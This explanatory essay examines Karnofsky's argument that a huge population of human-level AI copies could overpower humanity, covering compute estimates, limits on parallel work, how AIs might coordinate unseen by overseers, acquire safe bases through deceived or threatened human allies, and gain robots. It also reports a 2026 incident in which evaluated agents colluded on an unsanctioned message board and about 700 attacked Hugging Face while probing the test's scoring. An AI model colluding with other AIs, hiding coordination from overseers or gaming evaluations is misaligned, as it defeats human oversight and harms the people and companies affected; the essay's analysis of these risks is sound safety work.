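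However, reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length before they answer, and a model that writes more tokens per task costs more to run. Ord gives the example that if a model needs a hundred times as much computing per task, its developer could run only a hundredth as many copies. *Scaling inference*, a LessWrong post written after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, puts the increase at about a thousand times what people had expected. At the time, running o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on a test of visual reasoning. The post concludes that if the first human-level AIs are this expensive, Karnofsky's scenario is much less plausible, and a single system of superior quality becomes slightly more worrying by comparison.

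The same post estimates that the cost of running models was falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in cost would be offset in three years. Expensive reasoning would therefore probably limit the number of copies at first, but is unlikely to do so for long.

### How many digital workers current computers could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. One digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do.

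It first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 could produce in a day, in two ways:

- OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models. An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one of Nvidia's H100 chips. At realistic efficiency, these chips could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
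- ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter as much again for customers who use the model through their own software, this comes to about 20 trillion tokens.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI then decided how many tokens equal a day of human work. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, a day's work takes 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. But in tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run only 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers. Epoch AI weighed these approaches together to reach its central estimate of 7 million.

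The interval is so wide partly because the number of AI tokens needed to match a human token varies with the task. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would, but may need a great many to fix a difficult program. On tasks that GPT-5 could not do at all, no number of copies could have replaced even one worker. The estimate of 7 million therefore indicates roughly how many human-level copies OpenAI could run if a future model could do everything a remote worker does using similar compute. It does not mean that OpenAI already had that many.

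Epoch AI also tried a method much closer to Karnofsky's. If the human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same 10²⁵ FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 workers. With Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴, it would support just over a million.

This reverses the earlier comparison, in which the brain-based method gave the larger number, because GPT-5 takes little computing to run. Producing a working day's worth of tokens at the pace of human thought would take GPT-5 between 1/120 and 1/20 of the computing that Karnofsky allowed for one of his copies over the same eight hours. If an AI could reach human level at the size of GPT-5 without using many more tokens per task, his assumptions would give far too few copies. If human-level work needs a much larger model or much longer reasoning, they may give too many.

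OpenAI has more computing power than the October estimate assumed. That estimate was based on a total of about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, with 44 per cent used to run models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Part of the difference may be growth, since OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during the year.

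Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the new figure comes from the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI disclosed and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on rented computers gave 1.64 million, so the figure does not depend heavily on one method.

In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its computing to run models for customers and the other half for research and training. Half of 1.74 million H100 equivalents is 870,000. If the number of digital workers rises in proportion, the October estimate of 7 million becomes about 13 million. A developer that stopped research and training and used those computers to run copies too could double this to about 26 million.

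OpenAI's computers are also only part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.58 million H100 equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. Together with OpenAI, these companies had about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide.

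At the rate in the October estimate, that worldwide supply could run roughly 175 to 230 million digital workers. That number is close to Karnofsky's several hundred million, but these workers would have only GPT-5's abilities and would occupy every AI chip on Earth. With Epoch AI's figure for the brain instead, the same chips would support only about 3 million.

Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which implies about another fourfold increase in computing. For OpenAI, that would mean around 50 million digital workers if each one still needed the same amount of computing. But the world's supply of AI computing was only tripling each year. If the leading companies kept growing faster than that, they would eventually use most of the world's AI chips, and could then grow only as fast as factories made more.

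### Other estimates

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the computers that trained it. He put their capacity at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and GPT-4's requirement at about 10¹² FLOP per token, which gives 3 million tokens per second, or 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. He then assumed Chinchilla scaling, with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data in each new generation, so the number would rise to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. These figures count copies of particular models rather than human-level workers.

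Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a higher estimate in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted many millions of copies, and perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people, soon after human-level AI arrived. He assumed that the price of a token from the best models would stay roughly constant as they improved, because GPT-4 by then cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. He also counted a person's internal monologue as about 100 tokens a minute, whereas Davidson's figure works out at 600. This difference alone means that the same computers could run six times as many human equivalents by Aschenbrenner's count as by Davidson's.

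Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a developer could use its training computers to run "millions" of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Dean forecast fewer copies for *AI 2027* because he assumed that the leading company would use only 6 per cent of its computing to run AI researchers and much more for the experiments they design. In his summary, he forecast a million copies by the end of 2027, thinking at 50 times human speed. In his detailed table, he forecast 600,000 for the last quarter of that year, each producing about 430 tokens per second. Using Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens per person per working day, the copies in the table would still produce as much as about 93 million people.

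The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a much lower estimate in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a comment he posted on LessWrong in late 2024. He supposed that the first AIs able to match top human experts would cost ten times as much per hour, or $3,000 instead of $300. OpenAI was spending about $570,000 an hour on computing. If spending tripled every year, a leading company would have about $15 million an hour to spend three years later, enough to run 5,000 of these AIs. Each could work about four times as many hours as a human expert, so they would be equivalent to 20,000 people.

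The tenfold cost is an assumption, and current AI systems are often much cheaper than people for the work they can do. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could fix a program for $1 to $10, while an engineer would take an hour and earn $50 to $100. The first AI to match the best experts might still be expensive, because it may reach that level only by reasoning at enormous length.

Greenblatt expected the number of copies to grow. He pointed out that GPT-4o mini, a small model released a year and a half after GPT-4, was about a hundred times cheaper and perhaps roughly as capable. If efficiency improved fiftyfold in a year, 20,000 copies would become a million. He thought copies might be scarce for three months or less.

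He also noted that by the time expert-level copies were plentiful, the developer could probably also run a few substantially superhuman systems. If he is right, a large population of merely human-level AIs might never exist without superhuman ones alongside it, and the arguments from population and from superintelligence would start to apply at almost the same time.

| Estimate | What it counts | Number | Speed of each copy |
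|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Human-level copies running for a year, around 2036 | About 300 million | No claim that it exceeds human speed |
| Davidson | Copies of GPT-4 | 300,000 | 10 tokens per second |
| Aschenbrenner | Equivalent number of people, soon after human-level AI | Perhaps 100 million | More than 10 times human speed soon afterwards |
| Amodei | Copies on the computers that trained them | Millions | 10 to 100 times human speed |
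| Dean | AI researchers at one company, late 2027 | 600,000 to 1 million | 430 tokens per second, or 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI | Digital workers at OpenAI in 2025, on tasks AI could do | 7 million | Included in the total |
| Greenblatt | Equivalent number of top experts, about 2027 | 20,000 at first | Included in the total |

### Number and speed are separate

A million copies at ten times human speed do as much work in a day as ten million at human speed, so many of these estimates combine the number of copies and their speed into one figure. That figure does not show how long the copies would take to finish work they cannot split up.

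A developer can run fewer copies at a higher speed or more copies at a lower speed, but faster copies use more chip time per token. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model from memory, and one reading can serve hundreds of copies at once. Sharing each reading among many copies saves chip time but makes each copy slower. To speed them up, the developer serves fewer at a time and spreads the model across several chips, so that each chip has less to read.

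In Dean's example, a thousand of the specialised chips he expected to exist in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The second option makes each copy thirty times faster but cuts total output to about a fifteenth.

Producing tokens quickly is also different from thinking quickly. Amodei based his figure of 10 to 100 times human speed on how fast models read and write a page of text, but a model may need to write far more than a person would to solve the same problem. If GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, then at 100 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can write, it would take between 17 minutes and almost three hours. That could make it over three times as fast as the person or nearly three times as slow. Ord similarly argues that future systems may be slower than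 humans if they reach human ability mainly by reasoning for longer.

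## Whether numbers turn into power

Several hundred million AI copies run by a developer could overpower humanity only if extra copies kept adding useful work, the copies pursued the same aim, and they turned their work into money, machines and human support. Karnofsky concentrated on the last of these conditions. He said little about how much each extra copy would add, and he assumed the shared aim so that he could ask what would follow from it.

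### What extra copies can speed up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. The same is true of extra workers. If *N* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, and one of them has to do the rest alone, they finish sooner than a single worker would by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

This is Amdahl's law, which has the same form as the formula for faster thinking, with the number of workers in place of the speed. It limits the speedup to 1/(1 − *p*). If workers can share 95 per cent of a job, no number of them can make it more than 20 times faster, so a job that would take one person a hundred weeks would still take at least five.

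| Copies | Half the job can be shared | 95 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times faster | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 500 |
| 300 million | 2.0 | 20 | 1,000 |

On the hundred-week job, the first thousand copies bring almost all of the benefit. The other 299,999,000 would together save about sixteen hours.

Faster copies also shorten the work that can't be divided among them. If each copy worked at ten times human speed, the last five weeks would shrink to half a week. But neither speed nor numbers can make an experiment run faster. Suppose that 85 per cent of the time on a project goes on work that copies can share, 10 per cent on thinking that has to happen in order, and 5 per cent on waiting for results. Unlimited copies at human speed would finish the project 6.7 times as fast, and unlimited copies at ten times human speed would finish it 16.7 times as fast.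 The wait for results would limit even infinitely fast copies to finishing it 20 times as fast.

But Amdahl's law describes a single job of fixed size, and a takeover would consist of many jobs. Three hundred million copies could form 300,000 teams of a thousand, each finishing its own job nearly 20 times as fast as one worker would. Running a hundred thousand businesses or winning over a million people can be divided this way. Developing a new weapon is much harder to divide, because engineers cannot design the second version until they know what went wrong with the first.

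Numbers also help with problems that nobody knows how to approach, since many copies can try different ideas at once. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of working, a thousand attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and five thousand give more than 99 per cent. But these figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Copies of one model have the same training and may all overlook the same thing, in which case more attempts would fail for the same reason.

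Copies that share a job also have to communicate. Ten workers form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost half a million, so the members of a large group can't all talk to each other. Companies and armies use layers of managers instead. If each manager directs ten others, 300 million copies need about nine layers, and at every layer someone has to condense what many workers know into what one manager can absorb.

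*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presses this point about management by asking how a manager at a commodity trading firm would cope with a hundred, a thousand or a million new staff. A million drones watching over a city might be fairly easy to direct, but a thousand office workers would need job descriptions, a hierarchy and a carefully planned order of work to avoid getting in each other's way. The author concedes that scientific research may be easier to divide up, that organisations would have years to prepare with weaker AI, and that more powerful AIs might supervise the rest.

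### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers can already test some of this on AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as web browsers. Kim, Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They ran 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In others, the agents debated as equals. The remaining teams had a lead agent that divided up the work and checked it, and in some of these the other agents could also talk to each other.

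Teamwork greatly raised or lowered the agents' scores, depending on the task. On a test of financial analysis, single agents scored 34.9 per cent on average, and teams with a lead agent scored 63.1 per cent. On a test of planning in the video game Minecraft, single agents scored 56.8 per cent, and teams whose agents worked separately scored 17.0 per cent. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning and slightly worse at fixing software faults.

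Kim and colleagues looked at records of the agents' work to find out why. In financial analysis, a single agent had to search news and company filings one after another and covered few of them in depth, whereas a team could search several at once. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team with a lead agent split this into three jobs, only one of which was necessary. The other two were researching a recipe that was available instantly and checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

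Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so adding agents left less computing power for each one. Their results therefore do not show that adding copies itself does harm. Karnofsky's population would have more computing power as it grew, and a manager could leave idle any copies that were getting in the way. In a well-run population, extra copies might stop helping with a particular job, but they should not make it go worse.

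Kim and colleagues also found that teamwork tended to worsen results on tasks that a single agent could already complete more than 45 per cent of the time. Better models may therefore have less use for teams on today's tasks, but they will also attempt harder ones. One human-level copy would presumably succeed at overpowering humanity far less than 45 per cent of the time, so this finding does not suggest that teamwork would backfire there.

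The experiments give some support to the idea that a population of AIs would need leaders. By one measure, which tracks the extra computing that coordination failures cause, mistakes spread about four times as much among agents working separately as in teams where a lead agent checked the work (17.2 against 4.4). Failure rates rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in their results, and the strongest AI models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to what later systems could do.

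Other researchers have found that the benefits of adding agents level off or reverse. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a paper on software development by teams of agents, attributes this to agents repeating each other's work, being too similar and spending more effort on coordination as their number grows. The title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), in which Fred Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

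Doing more work also does not always produce proportionally more results. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan School of Management, September 2026) describes a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. In the study, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

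Amdahl's law gives a rough way to interpret this. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases came out 1.3 times faster, coding was about 36 per cent of the work behind each release. Even instant coding would then have increased the rate of releases by only 56 per cent. This calculation is only an illustration, because it uses the largest reported increase and treats increases in activity as increases in speed.

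Human-level AIs, by definition, could also do the reviewing, testing and planning that coding tools leave to people, which would remove much of this bottleneck. But they could not make people want more software or give them more time to try it. If the AIs needed to earn money by selling their work, this would limit their income however many copies there were.

### Why the copies would have the same aim

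The copies' work would threaten humanity only if they directed it to the same end. A common objection to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single actor could bring down civilisation. He replied on Cold Takes that this balance of power would not help if AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate, because the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. His reply is correct if the AIs side with each other, but people who raise the objection doubt that they would.

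In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He expected the superintelligences to cooperate with each other and exclude humanity, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot take part in its agreements.

Point 35 is about using one AI to check another. Suppose one AI designs a technology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that the commitment is binding, it has a reason to approve a design that will kill everyone. Yudkowsky concluded that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent.

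However, he added that verifying such a commitment "excludes human-level intelligences". He also described a simpler version, in which the designer hides in its plans a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but only a superhuman checker could see this. Neither version would work for Karnofsky's copies, so the population argument needs another explanation of how they would come to act together.

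Identical copies are the obvious candidates for cooperation. *Proof of Collusion*, an essay on cooperation between AIs, contrasts cooperation between identical programs, or "twins", with cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. The standard example for both is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Twins with the same information will make the same choice. Each can therefore work out that they will either both betray or both cooperate, and can choose to cooperate.

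Programs that are not twins can achieve the same result if each follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate with me". A result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows that both proofs can succeed, even though each seems to depend on the other. *Proof of Collusion* points out that the programs don't need similar designs or similar goals. But they must be able to prove things about each other's behaviour. In a modern AI, that behaviour depends on billions of numbers that human researchers cannot yet interpret, and an AI with roughly human abilities would have the same trouble.

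Human-level copies would therefore have to rely mainly on being alike. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* cites the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who expects the first generation of highly capable AIs to be either all aligned or all misaligned, because other developers will copy the first design that works. He thinks nearly identical AIs should be able to coordinate easily.

The critique also gives several reasons for doubt. Developers adjust copies for different jobs, and future models may keep learning while they work, so copies could become less alike the longer they are used. People have evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years and still often misjudge each other. The critique cites the researcher Kaj Sotala, who wrote that a group of AIs would need particular design features, such as common goals and no self-interest, to reach its full potential as a united force.

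Self-interest matters here because copies with identical motives can still have conflicting aims. Two copies that both want the world to contain more paperclips share a goal, but two that each want to keep themselves running, or to get a high score on their own task, may be rivals. Knowing how many copies there are is therefore not enough to tell whether Karnofsky's copies would form an army, because that depends on what kind of goal training produces.

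The more alike the copies are, the more easily each can predict what the others will do, but the more likely they are to share blind spots. A population of many different models would be better at solving unfamiliar problems but would find it harder to stay united.

Different AIs might still form an alliance, as people with different interests do when they expect to benefit. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects the hope that people could prevent this by setting AIs against each other. That hope rests on the AIs having no loyalty to one another and on people being able to move first, since they decide where and under what conditions each AI runs. The essay treats the usual replies, about decision theory and AIs reading each other's code, as plausible enough, but these apply far better to superintelligences than to human-level AIs. An alliance of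 human-level AIs would depend on ordinary bargaining, and its members would have the usual opportunities to cheat.

An alliance of AIs would also have to deal with new AIs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's post pointed out that an AI that waits for a better opportunity gives people time to build other AIs, which may have different goals and may strike first. The alliance could try to recruit each new model or take control of its training, but until it succeeded, waiting would have risks as well as benefits.

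An alliance is still possible. In the same discussion, someone who agreed that the AIs' goals might conflict said they would still feel extremely nervous if the main argument against catastrophe was that AIs able to defeat humanity together would fail to team up. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make an alliance likely.

### Whether AIs could trust each other without people noticing

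Even if copies shared an aim, each would need to know that the others shared it, because a copy that proposed rebellion to the wrong listener would expose itself. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought Karnofsky had underestimated this difficulty. The AIs would have to want to coordinate, be willing to and be able to, and every method of building trust between AIs that the commenter had seen would also help people oversee them. Karnofsky had suggested that AIs might email each other. The commenter asked whether a person could then pose as an AI and ask about the plans, and whether the overseers would read the mailboxes.

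More sophisticated methods have the same problem. If one AI can examine another closely enough to confirm its goals, the company that owns the second AI can probably use the same method with better access. The commenter expected companies to run many such checks on their own systems, largely with the help of other AIs, and saw no clear reason why AIs with different owners would be transparent to each other. So it is often unrealistic to assume that AIs could easily establish trust with each other while aligning them remains hard.

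Karnofsky replied that the commenter seemed to be assuming powerful alignment techniques, such as "digital neuroscience" (examining an AI's internal workings to learn what it is thinking) or systems of checks and balances between AIs. He wrote that people disagree about whether these will be available, and that the question was outside the scope of his post.

The commenter replied that the objection did not depend on powerful techniques. It would apply whether alignment turned out to be easy or hard, because it is about how the two difficulties are related. Karnofsky's answer does not address this. He could reasonably leave it out of a post that assumed coordination, but anyone who uses the post to argue that a takeover is likely has to address it.

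Identical copies are a partial exception to the objection. A copy can learn something about the others by considering what it would do itself, without sending a message or letting anyone inspect it. But it still has to tell whether a message comes from another copy or from a person testing it. People can also reason from one copy to the others, so a company that catches one copy plotting has learned something about millions more.

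Another commenter replied that an AI much cleverer than the tools for inspecting it could probably get around them. This may well be right, but it depends on the AI being cleverer, so it supports the argument about superintelligence, not the one about numbers. The original commenter did not think oversight would make the world safe anyway, because companies and states would still pursue their own interests through their AIs, and nobody knows how to align companies and states with humanity either.

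### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A brief independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

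This is good evidence that AIs don't need to be superintelligent to cooperate in large numbers. Present systems cannot verify each other's commitments in the way Yudkowsky described, so the agents must have cooperated without this ability. Their joint project also did not fail in the way Kim and colleagues saw in Minecraft, where coordinating took so much effort that the team did worse than a single agent.

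The attack is much weaker evidence that AIs would share an aim. According to METR, the agents that joined it seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. All the agents were in the same evaluation, which gave them a common reason to be interested in the scoring. That reason would disappear when the evaluation ended, and copies doing different jobs for different customers would not have it. The incident does not show that the agents had any lasting aim or wanted power over people. About 500 of them did not join the attack, and even the full 1,200 would be only one in 250,000 of a population of 300 million.

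The incident also partly supports the commenter's objection about trust. The message board that let the agents work together also left a record, but investigators studied it only after the attack. The record helped people understand what had happened but did not prevent it.

### Money and human allies

Karnofsky compared the copies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thought people would be right to worry about such an enemy even though it had no bodies on Earth. The comparison is helpful, but it puts the AIs out of people's reach. They would have to gain that advantage, because their computers would be in buildings that people own.

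If 300 million copies each earned $100,000 a year, they would bring in $30 trillion, compared with a world economy of about $100 trillion in 2021. But pay would fall sharply if so many skilled workers arrived at once. Karnofsky mentions trading on financial markets as a source of income, but much of what one trader gains another loses, so millions of equally good traders could not all get rich. The income would also go to the developer by default. To use it against people, the AIs would have to divert it or earn their own through humans who acted for them.

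*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* doubts that the copies' ideas would make money quickly. A new physical product needs several rounds of design, a manufacturer, trials, regulatory approval and a sales campaign, while competitors lobby against it. New medicines take about 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and new energy technologies can take decades. The critique assumes that the first developer would have human-level AI to itself for only six months to two years. But it accepts that investors would probably lend money against valuable ideas long before anyone turned them into products, and software reaches customers much sooner.

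Karnofsky thought AIs would need only a fairly modest amount of property where they were safe from shutdown, because a very large population of them could fit into a small space. He expected them to get it partly through human allies, whom they could win over with deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. An ally can own land and sign contracts, so a base for AIs could look like an ordinary business. The head of a government or an AI company would be a far more valuable ally than most.

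When a commenter asked whether past collisions between civilisations were a preview of such a conflict, Karnofsky agreed that they were quite analogous and often disastrous for the losers. Another commenter gave the conquistadors as an example. In Mexico, a few hundred Spaniards began a campaign that destroyed the Aztec Empire with the help of better weapons, a smallpox epidemic and many thousands of local allies. The conquest is good evidence that a force can win through people who join it for their own reasons, but it is an odd example for an argument about numbers because the Spaniards were heavily outnumbered.

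### Robots

The conquistadors kept many of the people they defeated alive to work for them. AIs would have a similar reason to keep people alive while the AIs relied on human infrastructure. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that AIs therefore could not gain from defeating humanity until they had robots, either to replace human workers or to force them to keep working. The commenter added that robots with human physical abilities were still far off in 2022, and that building enough of them would take a long time.

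Another commenter thought the AIs would not need to replace the whole economy, only to survive and build up from there. Even if they took thirty years after the end of humanity to start making their own computer chips, they could use existing chips and scrap materials until then. The first commenter replied that they would still need to generate power, transport fuel and replace robots as they wore out. This might take as many workers as a small city's economy, which meant at least many thousands of humanoid robots, though a million would probably be enough.

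This is a more serious obstacle for human-level AIs than for the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's argument, which could invent its own means of production. Millions of copies could design better robots, but people would have to build the first factories. Karnofsky expected people to build them willingly, because robots would be profitable. He also expected that AIs would end up operating many vehicles, robots and military drones as part of their normal work.

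The obstacle also depends on what counts as defeat. If the AIs have to kill everyone and survive, they need robots first. Karnofsky's definition also includes enslaving people or forcibly containing them. Human rulers have often controlled large populations by paying or threatening some people to guard the rest. AIs with enough human allies might do the same with few robots, but they would depend on those allies staying loyal.

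### Whether the copies would be like rebelling slaves

Another objection compares human-level AIs to slaves. A commenter argued that a large slave population could revolt, but that slave revolts have historically failed and people would take fairly obvious precautions if their AIs seemed capable of one. Coordinating billions of AIs would also require some kind of AI government, which would give people a target. The commenter doubted that the situation would ever arise, because AI was unlikely to stay at the human level for long.

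History supports the claim that most slave revolts fail, but some have succeeded. The Haitian Revolution began in 1791 and ended with an independent state in 1804. The enslaved people of the colony greatly outnumbered everybody else, as Karnofsky's copies might in time. The Mamluks of Egypt were a much smaller group. The country's rulers had bought them as slaves, trained them to fight and made them the army, which enabled them to take power in 1250.

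The Mamluks are probably the closer comparison. Most enslaved people had no weapons, little education and few ways to communicate over long distances. Karnofsky's copies would have the skills of engineers and scientists, would communicate over networks, and might already run companies and military equipment. One important difference from the Mamluks is that the copies' owners could inspect them and shut them down. Even so, what people put the copies in charge of could matter more than how many there were.

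*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* reaches roughly the same conclusion. Its author finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but does not think it depends on hundreds of millions of copies, and pays more attention to what governments would do. At 2021 prices, the training run that Karnofsky assumed would cost about $10 trillion. The author notes that the price of computing was halving every two and a half to four years, which would lower the cost to between $160 billion and $740 billion by 2036. The author expects a government to back a project of that size and strategic importance.

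A government in a tense rivalry with another great power might use its AIs for military research, surveillance and the control of territory before it used them to make money. To protect them from sabotage and attack, it might also build secure sites with their own power supplies and isolated staff. Karnofsky supposed that the AIs would need to trick or persuade people into providing a safe base. In this scenario, a state would build one for them because it feared its rival more than it feared its own AIs.

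## How much warning there would be

A population of AIs as large as a country's would be hard to miss, but people could notice it without seeing evidence that the AIs were dangerous. How much warning people would get depends largely on how long AI stays at about the human level, because what people learn from human-level AIs may not apply to much smarter ones.

### How long AI might stay at the human level

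If Bostrom was right that each form of superintelligence can build the others, more copies might bring the human-level stage to an end sooner. The AI company that owned them would have an obvious reason to let them work on a smarter system, since it could sell the result.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanked for discussions behind his post, gave rough numbers for this in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Tens of thousands of people were then doing AI research, and factories were making tens of millions of advanced chips a year. If each chip could run an AI as good as the best human researchers, and the AIs worked 168 hours a week, he thought the research workforce would jump to the equivalent of hundreds of millions of people.

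Shulman concluded that human-level AI would arrive deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development, because weaker AIs would already have been doing part of the research. He thought people should watch for AI that raised researchers' productivity by 50 or 100 per cent. That might cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from eight months to four, and the improved AI would then help even more.

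In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky also said that the level of ability an AI needs to go on to become strongly superintelligent should not be very far above human, and may be below it. His example was the mathematician John von Neumann, if he had access to his own source code and could try out altered versions of himself.

Several things could make the human-level stage last longer. Current methods might stall at about that point, or produce AIs that fall slightly short of the ability original research requires. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could leave developers with only the chips they already had. Large training runs take months, however many researchers there are. Governments might also intervene, and would be more likely to at this stage than earlier, because politicians would find it hard to dismiss AIs that could do any remote job.

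A long period of human-level AI would not necessarily be safe. As long as developers kept adding chips, the number of AI copies would keep growing, and people would face the situation Karnofsky described.

### A simple model of the feedback

Suppose AIs do all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. When they double the efficiency of their software, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But research gets harder as the easy ideas are used up. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

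To double efficiency once, the AIs must then multiply the total research by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AIs are available to do it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Each doubling is quicker than the last if *r* is above 1, and slower if *r* is below 1. The table is only an illustration, and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

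| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 18 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | About 17 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | About 13 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times more efficient, so a company that started with 300,000 copies could run 300 million on the same chips. It could also use the extra capacity to train a smarter model. The ten doublings would take less than a year and a half or most of two decades, depending on a modest difference in *r*.

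The amount of warning also depends on the starting speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. If the first doubling took nine months instead of four, ten doublings would take over three years at *r* = 1.5 and about 40 years at *r* = 0.7.

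At *r* = 1.5, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about 19 months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point, but nobody knows whether it would fall after three doublings or thirty.

### Estimates of the feedback

Shulman's figures suggested a high *r*. Over the period he cited, computing power per dollar rose about a million-fold (20 doublings), while the research workforce grew 18-fold (just over four doublings). When a workforce grows at a steady rate, the total research it has done grows at the same rate, so these figures imply an *r* of nearly 5. For AI software, he cited evidence that efficiency was doubling in less than a year while the workforce took several years to double.

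The figure for hardware is a poor guide to how fast an AI company could improve its systems without new chips. A better chip design helps only once a factory has made the chips, but a company can install better software on every chip it already owns. Shulman therefore expected software to lead the process, and later researchers have concentrated on it.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But the Effective Altruism Forum essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models whose ranges fall on both sides of 1, and warns that these estimates rest on very imperfect measures of research effort and progress.

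Part of the difficulty is that computing power and research effort grew together for years, so an apparent improvement in software may be due to bigger computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of copies depends on how efficiently they run them, and *r* may differ between the two.

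A deeper problem is that the simple model treats researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Soares made much the same objection when he compared trained engineers with six-year-olds.

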